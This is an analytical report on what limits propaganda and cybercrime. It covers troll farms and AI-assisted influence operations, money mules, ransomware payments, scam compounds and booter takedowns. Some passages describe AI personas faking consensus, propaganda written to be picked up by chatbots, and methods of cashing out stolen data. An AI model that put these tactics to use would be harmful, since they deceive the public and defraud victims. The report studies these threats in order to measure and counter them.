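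## Reaching an audience: state troll farms

A propagandist usually needs to reach far more people than a drug dealer, who can live off a few dozen regular customers. Publishing is easy, because social media accounts are free and AI models can write posts in dozens of languages. Being noticed and believed is harder, because people see a limited number of posts a day and doubt much of what they see. Distributing a message means getting it in front of real people in a form they might take seriously.

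Troll farms, organisations whose staff post propaganda under false identities, show how much the need to reach an audience limits misuse. The best-resourced have money, skilled staff and a government that protects them from arrest. If they still change few minds, it is probably because few people see their messages or few believe them.

### From posts to changed minds

Four measures of an influence operation are easily confused. Output is the number of posts it publishes, and exposure is how often real people see them. Engagement covers likes, shares and comments. Effect is the change in what people believe or do. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that only changes in behaviour show influence, and that researchers must compare those changes with what would probably have happened anyway. Estimating marginal risk requires the same comparison.

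A rough formula connects these measures:

people influenced = posts × readers per post × share of readers influenced

If an operation publishes 1,000 posts, each post has 20 real readers, and one reader in 2,000 changes their mind, the operation influences ten people. An AI model that writes ten times as many posts would raise this to 100, provided the new posts find as many readers as the old ones. Volume can therefore matter even when each post has little effect. But more posts won't help if the only readers are the operation's other fake accounts.

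Even view counts can overstate how many people saw a post. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a Russian bot network called Matryoshka posted fake videos on X in which celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the clips could gain 200,000 views in an hour and then no more. Fake engagement had inflated the counts, and the posts had almost no likes or reposts. Another Russian operation, Storm-1516, falsely accused the Texas Democrat James Talarico of sexual assault, and one post had more than 1.3 million views. That count does not show how many viewers were people or how many believed the accusation.

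### The Internet Research Agency

The best-known troll farm is the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, which tried to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, funded it. American prosecutors indicted the agency in 2018 and said it employed hundreds of people. They also said that by September 2016 the wider project it belonged to had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month, some of which paid for propaganda aimed at Russians and other audiences. Staff posed as Americans and worked shifts that matched American time zones. Staff who stayed in Russia had little reason to fear an American court.

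Facebook estimated that the agency published about 80,000 posts on its platform between 2015 and 2017, and that up to 126 million Americans might have seen at least one. That is well over a third of the population, but the total includes people who scrolled past a single post in two years along with any who read hundreds. Facebook also calculated that only about one in 23,000 items in its news feed came from the agency.

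*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) looked for effects on individual voters. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 1,500 Americans in April 2016, in October 2016 and shortly after the election. The respondents had agreed to share their Twitter account details, so the researchers could work out which Russian posts might have appeared in each person's feed. They then compared how views and votes changed among people with more exposure and people with less.

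One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposure to posts from Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. If the 70% figure also holds for that month, the most exposed 1% averaged about 280 Russian posts a day in their feeds, while everyone else averaged just over one.

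Most of the exposure was among strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result for late 2017. They combined survey data on 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users with records of the agency's accounts. Interacting with those accounts had no substantial effect on any of six political attitudes and behaviours. The people most likely to interact with them were very interested in politics, used Twitter more than once a day and mostly followed people who shared their views. The trolls may have failed to polarise Americans because they mainly reached people who were already polarised.

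### What the surveys could have missed

Neither study was a randomised experiment, and neither could detect a very small effect. Trump won the presidency by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined margin of about 78,000 votes, or about 0.6% of the votes cast in those states. A survey of 1,500 people cannot reliably detect a shift of that size. The results are evidence against the idea that the agency's tweets swayed large numbers of voters, but they cannot show whether the tweets changed the outcome of such a close election.

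Both studies were also limited to Twitter. Bail told PsyPost (*Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*, 2019) that his team had not examined whether trolls affect public trust or the news cycle. Trolls could plausibly have reached people through the news. Lukito and Wells (2018) found in *Columbia Journalism Review* that 32 of 33 major American news outlets had published at least one story containing a tweet from the agency, usually as an example of what ordinary people thought. Someone who saw the agency's tweets only in such stories would count as unexposed in a study of Twitter feeds.

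Averages can also hide effects on small groups. In May 2016 the agency used two Facebook pages to organise opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and people turned up to both. A national survey would not detect an effect on a few dozen people, but they could easily have become violent.

Trust is even harder to study, because people may lose confidence in an election without seeing any propaganda. Hearing that foreign trolls are everywhere may be enough. If so, news reports that exaggerate a troll farm's power could do more damage than its posts.

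### How far an operation spreads

Studies that link surveys to people's feeds can take years, so investigators need a faster measure. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* proposed sorting influence operations into six categories, based on whether their messages have spread beyond the operation's own accounts and the community where they started. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which uses the scale to rate operations it catches misusing its models.

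| Category | How far the operation has spread | Examples rated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs (June 2026) |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The highest score among the five operations in its first report (2024) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Posts for Rybar, a Russian propaganda network (February 2026) |
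| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its messages | Articles by fake journalists working for an Iranian operation (October 2026) |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat its messages | A Russian operation with a fake think tank in Latin America (October 2026) |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of the operations described here |

The categories describe how a message spread more than how many people it reached. OpenAI put Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, at the top of Category 3. It rated one campaign in Argentina higher, at the low end of Category 4, because regional news sites had published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically had fewer than ten reactions and it may well have had fewer readers than Rybar.

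Ratings can also depend on appearances. OpenAI (2025) came to doubt its Category 3 rating of a Russian operation, which it had based largely on apparent "information partnerships". The operation's YouTube channel, which used an AI newsreader, averaged about 5,100 views a video, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or cited them in the media.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a different objection, that the scale works poorly for operations that do not depend on wide exposure. A campaign to frighten one dissident into silence can succeed while still in Category 1.

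### What AI has added so far

In 2024 Nimmo said that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution (KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*). OpenAI's first report that year, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, found no meaningful increase in audience from using its models. Its later reports are more mixed. The reports cover only operations that used OpenAI's models and that the company detected, and it has an interest in showing that it deals with misuse well.

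OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes something close to an experiment. A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven tweets, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most popular tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by a factor of about 700.

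Differences in wording or timing may explain the rest of the gap, and six tweets are a small sample. But the comparison is consistent with distribution being the bottleneck. A model can write a tweet in seconds, while gaining 600,000 followers usually takes years of work or a lot of money.

The same report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. One status report mentioned 300 operators in a single province. According to another, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

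In October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead. The user's reports mention experiments with open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, so the unit seems to have had alternatives. The campaign still found almost no audience. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

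The unit's harassment of dissidents may have done more harm. Its operators claimed to have posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States, and to have filed thousands of complaints against the X account of another dissident, Hui Bo. X had restricted that account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm why. The user also reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but harassment could plausibly have this effect. Victims usually read the messages they receive, so operators have little trouble reaching them, and AI can write as many messages as the operators want.

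### Getting past editors

Operations that placed stories in established news outlets seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI concluded this after comparing several campaigns, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The widest-reaching operation it had seen was Russian. The group ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The group also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament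 then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

AI contributed little to this success. The group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for its superiors, and in some of them it claimed credit for events it had not caused. It also made some fakes with AI, but these were a small part of its work. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake audio clip of a water company employee that led the Bolivian government to issue a denial. A forger with a good mimic could have made a similar clip before AI, though not as easily.

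AI mattered more to the Iranian operation. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their work. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, although these often drew little reaction. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. Editors reject clumsy prose, so better writing can help an operation reach readers through outlets that would otherwise turn it down.

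The highest rating OpenAI gave an operation rose from 2 in its first report to 5 in October 2026. This may show that operators are improving, but it may also reflect which operations the company happened to find. Other operations in 2026 did poorly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns whose posts mostly got little or no engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake institute that claimed to have experts such as Noam Chomsky. Of the 36 articles investigators checked, 34 were copies of other people's work. Most of the institute's social media posts had few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

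Other AI and social media companies reported similar results in 2025. Google found that state-backed groups used its Gemini models mostly for research, translation and drafting. Meta said it had removed networks from China, Iran and Romania before they built real audiences on its apps. Anthropic described a commercial operator that used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake personas and to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

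### Why AI could become more persuasive

These records mostly concern short posts that people can scroll past. Conversation may be more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. The researchers measured people's opinions before and after, and compared them with those of people who did not have a persuasive conversation.

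The models changed people's opinions, mainly by presenting many factual claims. Additional training made them up to 51% more persuasive, and suitable instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added much less. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The extra training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger closed model.

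This suggests that people's minds are easier to change than the surveys of Twitter users imply. But the researchers paid people to take part, while a troll farm would have to get strangers to start a political conversation and stay in it. It could advertise, as scammers already do to bring victims to a flirtatious chatbot, or join conversations that people are already having.

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn about the second possibility in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*. They describe groups of AI personas that remember past conversations, coordinate with each other and adjust to what works. Such personas could spend months in an online community before promoting anything, then make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. Human trolls can do this too, but each can maintain only a few convincing characters. If troll farms don't build trusted accounts because it takes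 too much labour, AI could ease the distribution bottleneck itself.

The evidence so far doesn't show that the swarms Schroeder and colleagues describe work on a large scale. Anthropic's case is the closest of those above, and the personas in it found people to talk to but no mass audience. However, a successful swarm would be harder to detect than a clumsy one, so public reports probably overrepresent failures.

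A propagandist can also write for chatbots instead of people. If a chatbot is trained on false articles, or finds them in a web search, it may repeat their claims to users who would never have visited the original site. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), a Bloomberg article, reports concern that America's rivals could try this.

Tests of how often chatbots repeat such false stories have produced very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network that had published about 3.6 million articles in the previous year. The chatbots repeated the false claims in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) reported a rate of about 5% in its own test, and found that chatbots mostly cited the network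 when reliable sources had written little about a topic. The choice of questions can account for much of the difference, and few people ask about obscure false stories. Still, mass-produced text that no human reads can reach an audience through chatbots, which makes producing text in bulk more valuable than it is on social media.

### Buying attention openly

Political campaigns also compete for attention, but they can buy it legally. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that year's US midterms. That is about 12 times what the Internet Research Agency's parent project would have spent in a year at its 2016 rate. The money went toward showing the ads to voters, which is still expensive even though AI has made ads cheap to produce. The total is little help in estimating how many votes AI changed, because campaigns would have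 run many of these ads anyway with ordinary footage.

A foreign troll farm cannot spend so freely, because American law bars foreigners from buying election ads and the largest platforms check the identity of political advertisers. The Internet Research Agency bought about $100,000 worth of Facebook ads between 2015 and 2017, before Facebook introduced those checks. A foreign government with more money could still pay local influencers or hide behind a domestic company, but each intermediary might expose the operation.

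## Money: turning stolen data into cash

A thief who has copied a million passwords still has to turn them into money that nobody can take back. Banks have centuries of practice at preventing this, so cashing out is often much harder than the theft. If cashing out is what limits this kind of crime, crime should grow when criminals find an easier way to collect. Ransomware did grow into a large industry after cryptocurrency gave them one.

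### Why a thief needs a money mule

Regulation E, a US consumer protection rule, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly, and most banks refund the whole amount. A customer could therefore try to defraud the bank by sending their savings to another account they secretly control, blaming a thief and claiming a refund. Since banks offer these refunds and stay in business, Florêncio and Herley infer in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that a customer with only a password can hardly ever make a transfer that the bank can neither trace nor reverse.

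A thief with a stolen password faces the same controls. Payments that banks cannot reverse, such as Western Union transfers, generally require someone to appear in person, show identification and sign. Opening an account under a false name takes forged documents and usually a visit to a branch with cameras, and the bank would freeze the account soon after the first fraudulent transfers arrived.

Thieves therefore recruit money mules to pass the money on. Many mules think they have found a real job, such as "account manager" for a foreign firm. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim notices, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

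| | Before the bank discovers the fraud | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The mule loses exactly what the thief gains. The thief needs the password only to make the mule's account appear to hold the money for a few days. If the mule cannot repay the money, a bank bears the loss. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley suggest that banks recover roughly 30% of the money from mules.

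A thief could also try to avoid attention by stealing small amounts, but taking $10,000 in transfers of $10 would require all 1,000 transfers to go unnoticed. If each has a probability *p* of detection, the chance that none is detected is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is above one half only if *p* is less than about 0.07%.

### Are mules the bottleneck?

Stolen passwords were plentiful when Florêncio and Herley were writing. Researchers who observed a single botnet for ten days found 8,310 banking passwords, equivalent to about 300,000 a year. The security journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer and brought a gang slightly less than $10,000. At one transfer per mule, using all the passwords from that botnet would have taken about 300,000 mules a year.

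Phishers' choice of targets also suggests that getting money out is the hard part. In 2007 PayPal handled $12 billion in payments, and 40% of phishing sites targeted it. Four of the largest American investment firms managed nearly $5 trillion between them but attracted less than 1% of attacks. One of the four, Fidelity, had weaker login protection than PayPal. Florêncio and Herley argue that phishers preferred PayPal because it exists to send money to strangers, while people mostly leave their savings at Fidelity. PayPal's popularity may explain part of the gap, because a mass email about PayPal reaches more people who have an account.

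The price of stolen passwords is weaker evidence. Sellers often asked for 5% or less of the account balance, and Florêncio and Herley argue that nobody would give up the rest if emptying the account were easy. But these were asking prices, and the two knew of no published study that had observed a sale. Prices could also be low because buyers pay little when so many sellers are cheats, as the two had proposed in earlier work.

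If mules are the bottleneck, making passwords somewhat harder to steal would not reduce fraud, and banks would do better to make mules harder to recruit or to spot their accounts sooner.

### The objection about small businesses

Regulation E does not protect companies. Krebs objected that the main victims of stolen banking passwords are small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their losses. The blogger jabenninghoff relays this objection in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* and largely agrees with it. The blogger also accuses Florêncio and Herley of highlighting the transfers that banks reversed and neglecting those they could not reverse.

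The paper's own five examples support both sides. Thieves took about $5 million from five organisations, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million (80%) of it. The remaining losses still averaged about $200,000 per organisation.

Florêncio and Herley reply that there are too few such businesses to support a huge criminal industry. The United States had 1.25 million businesses with between 10 and 1,000 employees in 2008. If thieves took $10,000 each from 1% of them every year, they would make $125 million a year. But both figures are assumptions, and the average loss in the five cases was about $200,000. At that average, the same number of victims would lose $2.5 billion. Cases that reach a journalist are probably larger than usual, so the true total could be well below $2.5 billion.

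If the objection is right, someone else bears the loss and its size might be different, but thieves would still need mules. Moving $800,000 out of a company's account at $9,000 a time would take nearly 90 transfers.

### The Target breach

Thieves can avoid recruiting mules by selling the data to other criminals, but then they depend on what the buyers can do with it. Between 27 November and 15 December 2013, thieves copied the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. Krebs on Security (2014) estimated that buyers used only 1 to 3 million of these cards for fraud. The estimate is based on data from three banks, which found fraud on 3–7% of the cards that Visa or Mastercard had reported to them as compromised.

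Buyers had to use the cards before the banks cancelled them, so the cards quickly lost value. The median price fell from $35.70 in December to $18 in February. If the thieves sold 2 million cards at the midpoint of these prices, they made $53.7 million, or about $1.34 for each card they had stolen. Stealing another 40 million cards would probably have added little to their income.

Credit unions and community banks still spent an estimated $200 million replacing 21.8 million cards after the breach, nearly four times what the thieves probably earned. The difficulty of turning stolen data into cash limits what thieves earn, but victims may have to pay to protect themselves even if nobody ever uses the data.

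### The banks behind spam

People who sell goods through spam have a different payment problem. Their customers want to pay, but the sellers need a bank that accepts card payments. Savage (2013) describes Click Trajectories, a project that looked for the bottlenecks in this business. From August to October 2010, researchers collected 968 million web addresses from spam and related feeds. They then placed hundreds of orders for drugs, replica goods and software, using a different card number each time to trace the payments.

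The researchers obtained payment details for 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. The banks were a control point because sellers could not easily replace them. A seller could replace a blocked web address for about a dollar, but opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of business.

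Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the parent company of the Latvian bank had already dropped the customer involved. It also warned that spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks, and that much spam does not sell anything directly. Within four months of the study, many of the sellers had changed banks, but others still used the same ones.

McCoy and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. Banks closed the sellers' merchant accounts, and some sellers of counterfeit software went out of business. Others found new banks and started screening orders to avoid test buyers. Sellers could not easily withstand these interruptions to payments because, by Savage's breakdown, they made a profit of only about 16% after costs.

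### Cryptocurrency and ransomware

The growth of ransomware is the best test of whether difficulty collecting money was holding criminals back. *The Impact of Cryptocurrency on Cybersecurity* (August, Dao and colleagues, 2025) dates the first documented attack to 1989 but describes the financial impact of ransomware in its early decades as negligible. Criminals had the idea and the software but no good way to collect ransoms.

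Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, lets an extortion victim send any amount to a stranger abroad, and no bank can reverse the payment. In 2013 CryptoLocker became the first major ransomware to combine strong encryption with a demand for cryptocurrency.

The table shows two estimates of what victims have paid since then. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) adds up payments that financial institutions report to it, including some attempted ones. Its recent figures come from *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counts payments to addresses it has linked to ransomware gangs anywhere in the world. Its latest totals come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

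| Year | FinCEN, $ million | Chainalysis, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 35 | – |
| 2014 | 11 | – |
| 2015 | 20 | – |
| 2016 | 181 | – |
| 2017 | 119 | – |
| 2018 | 102 | – |
| 2019 | 281 | – |
| 2020 | 527 | – |
| 2021 | 886 | – |
| 2022 | about 620 | – |
| 2023 | about 1,100 | about 1,100 |
| 2024 | 734 | 892 |
| 2025 | – | 820 so far |

Criminals could hardly have collected these sums through mules. The meat company JBS paid a gang $11 million, and moving that much would have taken more than 1,200 mules at $9,000 each. Bitcoin was used in 97% of the ransom transactions that institutions reported to FinCEN for 2022–2024.

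But cryptocurrency alone does not explain when ransom payments grew. Bitcoin was already seven years old when they first passed $100 million, and most of the growth came after 2018. One reason is that gangs increasingly attacked companies and public bodies, which can pay far more than individuals. Another is the division of labour. *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* (Cong, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) found that a few organised gangs dominated the trade, with physical offices, franchises and affiliates. Many gangs also operate from Russia, which rarely prosecutes people for attacking foreign companies.

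Safe havens help explain why the gangs survive but not why they grew when they did, because Russian-speaking bank thieves had enjoyed the same protection for years. The move to larger victims and the division of labour fit the timing of that growth better. Both would have been much less profitable without a way to collect millions of dollars from one victim and share it with partners in other countries. Cryptocurrency provided that, so it was probably necessary for growth on this scale, though not sufficient.

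Ransomware lets criminals make money by causing damage, which also weakens an argument by Florêncio and Herley. They had suggested that hackers' shift from vandalism to profit was good news, because causing damage is much easier than getting away with money.

Ransom totals are a poor measure of how much harm this has added. Some offenders would otherwise have stolen money in other ways. The gang behind GameOver Zeus, for example, emptied company bank accounts and also spread CryptoLocker. But the totals leave out the cost of disruption. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the ransoms Chainalysis found for that whole year. MGM Resorts refused to pay after a 2023 attack and put its losses at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. In a theoretical model, August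 and colleagues find conditions under which society is better off even though victims pay more in ransoms, because paying lets some of them avoid a larger loss.

Even with cryptocurrency, criminals still have to turn bitcoin into ordinary money without revealing who they are. Bitcoin payments are public, and Cong and colleagues argue that investigators can use this to trace and shut down the main gangs. Even so, Monero, which is much harder to trace, accounted for only about 2% of the ransom transactions in FinCEN's data. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, often freeze funds when they learn of illicit use.

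### Why ransom payments have fallen since 2023

Total ransom payments depend on three numbers:

total = attacks × share of victims who pay × average payment

Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025. Chainalysis's estimate of the share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% to 28%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If both figures cover the same attacks, the number of victims who paid fell by about a third (1.5 × 28 / 63.8 = 0.66). The total amount paid fell by only 8%, so the average payment must then have risen by about 40%.

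Even the 8% fall may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. It raised its 2024 total from $813 million to $892 million for that reason, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million. Payments were therefore roughly flat in 2025, after a clear fall in 2024 that FinCEN links to police action against two major gangs.

Chainalysis gives several reasons why fewer victims pay. Companies have become better at recovering from attacks, and regulators discourage payment. Some of the smaller gangs that replaced the large ones use poorly designed ransomware, so experts can unlock victims' files without paying.

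Many criminals now skip the encryption and threaten to publish stolen data instead. This takes less work, but a victim who pays gets only a promise that the criminals will delete their copy. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) traces the decline of this tactic through the campaigns of a gang called CL0P. Coveware, which helps companies deal with extortion, estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in CL0P's first such campaign in 2021. At the time, many companies thought paying would solve the problem.

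They have since had reasons to doubt it. In 2026 a leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents secret. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the incidents it handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without payment. The average payment fell by 45% from the previous quarter to about $1 million, while the median rose by 167% to $400,000. Coveware attributes this to large companies increasingly refusing multimillion-dollar demands when their systems still work, and to criminals demanding more from medium-sized ones.

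A survey by the security company Sophos casts some doubt on how steeply the payment rate has fallen. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that when criminals encrypted a victim's data, the victim paid 48% of the time, close to the four-year average. Criminals encrypted data in 56% of attacks, so about 27% of all attacks led to a payment after encryption (0.56 × 0.48). That is close to Chainalysis's 28%, but the survey does not show the same steep fall from earlier years. Chainalysis's rate may have fallen partly because gangs are claiming more attacks that did little damage.

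Some criminals specialise in breaking into company networks and selling the access. Their average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures in The Record. Chainalysis attributes the growing supply of access partly to AI and partly to malware that collects passwords. Ransom payments fell even as access became cheaper, which suggests that the bottleneck is now getting victims to pay rather than breaking in.

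### Growing without investors

Criminals also need capital to make money, but a gang has to fund its growth from its own profits, because outside investors would have to trust criminals with their money and no court would enforce the agreement.

Suppose a gang starts with $10,000 and can increase its capital by 10% a month. It will take four years to reach $1 million, and losing half its money to a cheat or a police seizure at any point adds seven months. A legitimate company with a convincing plan could raise the $1 million at the start.

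CL0P's 2021 campaign, for example, reportedly required an attack method that sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware thinks the campaign, which affected more than 100 organisations, earned the gang tens of millions. With returns like that, many criminals would have made the same investment if they could have borrowed the money.

Gangs can partly get around the problem by paying partners a share of the proceeds instead of a wage, as LockBit did. Free tools also help, because they save newcomers money that nobody would lend them. But neither can fund a large staff that has to work for months before a victim pays.

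### Scam compounds

Some fraudsters in South-East Asia did find the capital for such a staff and run scam compounds, many in former casinos and hotels in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. The owners often already had money, buildings and protection from local officials or armed groups. Traffickers attract workers with offers of ordinary jobs, and guards then force the workers to befriend strangers online and persuade them to put money into fake investments. In 2023 the UN human rights office reported estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be working under such conditions.

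Advance-fee fraud is limited by the weeks of attention each victim needs, and forced labour makes that attention cheap. The average investment fraud loss reported to the FBI in 2025 was $118,000. If every worker in a compound of 1,000 people found one victim a year who lost that much, the compound would take in $118 million. People with large losses are probably more likely to report them, which would inflate the average, but a tenth of that income would still cover the cost of food and guards many times over.

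These scams also avoid the problem that Florêncio and Herley described. Victims authorise the payments themselves, often in cryptocurrency, so the refund guarantee for unauthorised transfers generally does not apply. Criminals who still need help laundering the money can buy it. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, almost 20 times the year's ransom payments.

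AI models that could keep up these conversations would let a gang operate with far fewer workers, and therefore much less capital. They would help less with moving the money, and people on criminal forums discuss AI least in connection with cash-out.

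## Enforcement and defence: what takedowns, arrests and patches achieve

Scam compounds survive partly because local officials protect them. Most criminals have no such protection, so police action may be keeping their crimes small. "Enforcement and defence" covers four aims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Aim | What would show that it worked | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deter people | Fewer people take up the crime where police give a warning than in similar places where they don't | Talk of fear on criminal forums |
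| Remove offenders | The crime falls after arrests, and nobody takes over the offenders' customers | The number of arrests |
| Close a service | The whole trade shrinks, including at rival services | The closed service's own lost traffic |
| Make targets harder to harm | Protected targets suffer less, and unprotected ones do not suffer more | Careful owners may protect themselves first |

Hyundai and Kia's anti-theft software passed the last of these tests, since thefts fell even among cars without it.

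### Websites that sell attacks

The best measurements of the effects of police action come from studies of booters, websites that knock a target offline for a fee. Many booters send small forged requests to badly configured servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoys of these servers to record whom the booters try to attack.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used almost three years of these records. Their model predicts the number of attacks each week:

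log(expected attacks) = trend + season + effect of an event

After an FBI operation in December 2018, there were an estimated one-third fewer attacks, roughly, than expected from the trend and season (the estimated effect is −0.393, and e^−0.393 is about 0.68). The study found five significant falls.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent in normal weeks of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
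| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| A court sentences one of Mirai's authors, among other events (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

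The last column shows the size of each fall multiplied by its duration. By this measure, the FBI operation prevented about 6% of a year's attacks.

Some of these matches may be coincidences, because the researchers looked for unusual falls first and then for events that could explain them. Differences between countries make a causal link more likely. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell significantly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, presumably in revenge. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) used data from internet providers to study the December 2018 operation and also found only a temporary fall.

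The closure of a forum section had the longest effect, though it involved no arrests at the time. Customers lost the place where they found and compared booters. A replacement forum gained almost 800 members but closed in 2018, and its imitators failed. Prison sentences had no consistent effect.

Advertising did surprisingly well. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts, shown only in Britain, that told people searching for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began growing again a few months after the adverts ended.

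Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked because many young customers believed that using a booter was harmless and more or less legal. A warning can correct that belief cheaply. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). Such adverts would probably do much less to discourage people who already know they are committing a crime, such as ransomware gangs.

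### Bigger takedowns, similar results

In December 2022 the FBI and its partners seized the domains of 48 booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. This was about half of the booters then working. Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but with 80–90% fewer visits than before. Worldwide attacks fell by 20–40%, for six weeks at most. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures probably caused only part of the fall.

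In May 2023 the police seized another 11 booters, nine of which they had seized before. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. The operators had become faster at recovering, and those who lost their sites twice were typically back online an hour after registering a new domain.

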